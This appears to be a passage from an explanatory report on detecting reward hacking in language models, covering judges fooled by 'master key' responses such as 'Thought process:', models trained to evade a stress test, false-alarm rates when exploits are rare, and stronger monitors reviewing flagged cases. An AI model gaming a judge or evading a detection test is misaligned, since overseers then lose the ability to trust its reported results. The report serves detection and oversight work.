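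The master keys described earlier pass for a different reason. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as an answer to any question will also accept it when the question is reworded. An overseer can catch master keys by changing the task so that the right answer changes too. The judge should now reject an honest response to the old task, but it will still accept a master key.

A model may also learn to evade the test. Akter and colleagues gave models a description of the stress test and trained them to evade it. Recall fell to 68.7%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. Models face the same pressure whenever developers make such a test part of the reward, because only exploits that pass the test still earn reward. A pass therefore rules out only exploits that depend on the features the test changed.

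### False alarms when hacking is rare

A detector that works well on a test set can raise mostly false alarms in practice, because test sets usually contain far more hacking. Suppose a detector catches 81.7% of exploits, the recall that Akter and colleagues report for reinforcement learning, and wrongly flags 6% of honest outputs. If exploits are rare enough, most of the outputs it flags will be honest. The 6% is assumed but close to what Akter and colleagues' reported precision implies. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured false-positive rates from 2.2% to 35.3% when six language models looked for reward hacking in transcripts.

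The table shows results for 10,000 outputs. The first row uses the share of hacking in Akter and colleagues' test set. The other two rows use rates from Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found exploits in 13.9% of cases for models given reinforcement learning after their initial training and 0.6% for models without it.

| Share of outputs that are exploits | Exploits caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
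|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 472 | 79% |
| 13.9% | 1,136 | 517 | 69% |
| 0.6% | 49 | 596 | 8% |

When exploits are this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every exploit. In the last row, catching every exploit would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 33%. The main advantage of an exact renaming is that it avoids false alarms. Renaming the trains can't make a general rule about red cars fail, so an alarm is reliable however rare shortcuts are.

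Where no such test exists, the overseer can have a stronger model read the flagged cases. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a more capable monitor wrongly flagged at most 3 of 35 honest episodes and caught 6 to 11 of 14 exploits, depending on the prompt and the evidence it saw. These samples are small, and if the monitor read every output, a false alarm rate of 3 in 35 would still produce far more false alarms than real catches when exploits are rare. Long agent runs are also harder to review. Of the detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all their data, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many steps than on other material.

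Confirming an exploit also lets the developer repair the flaw behind it, which can prevent further cases. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment that made exploits harder reduced them by 87.7% without lowering the agents' task success.
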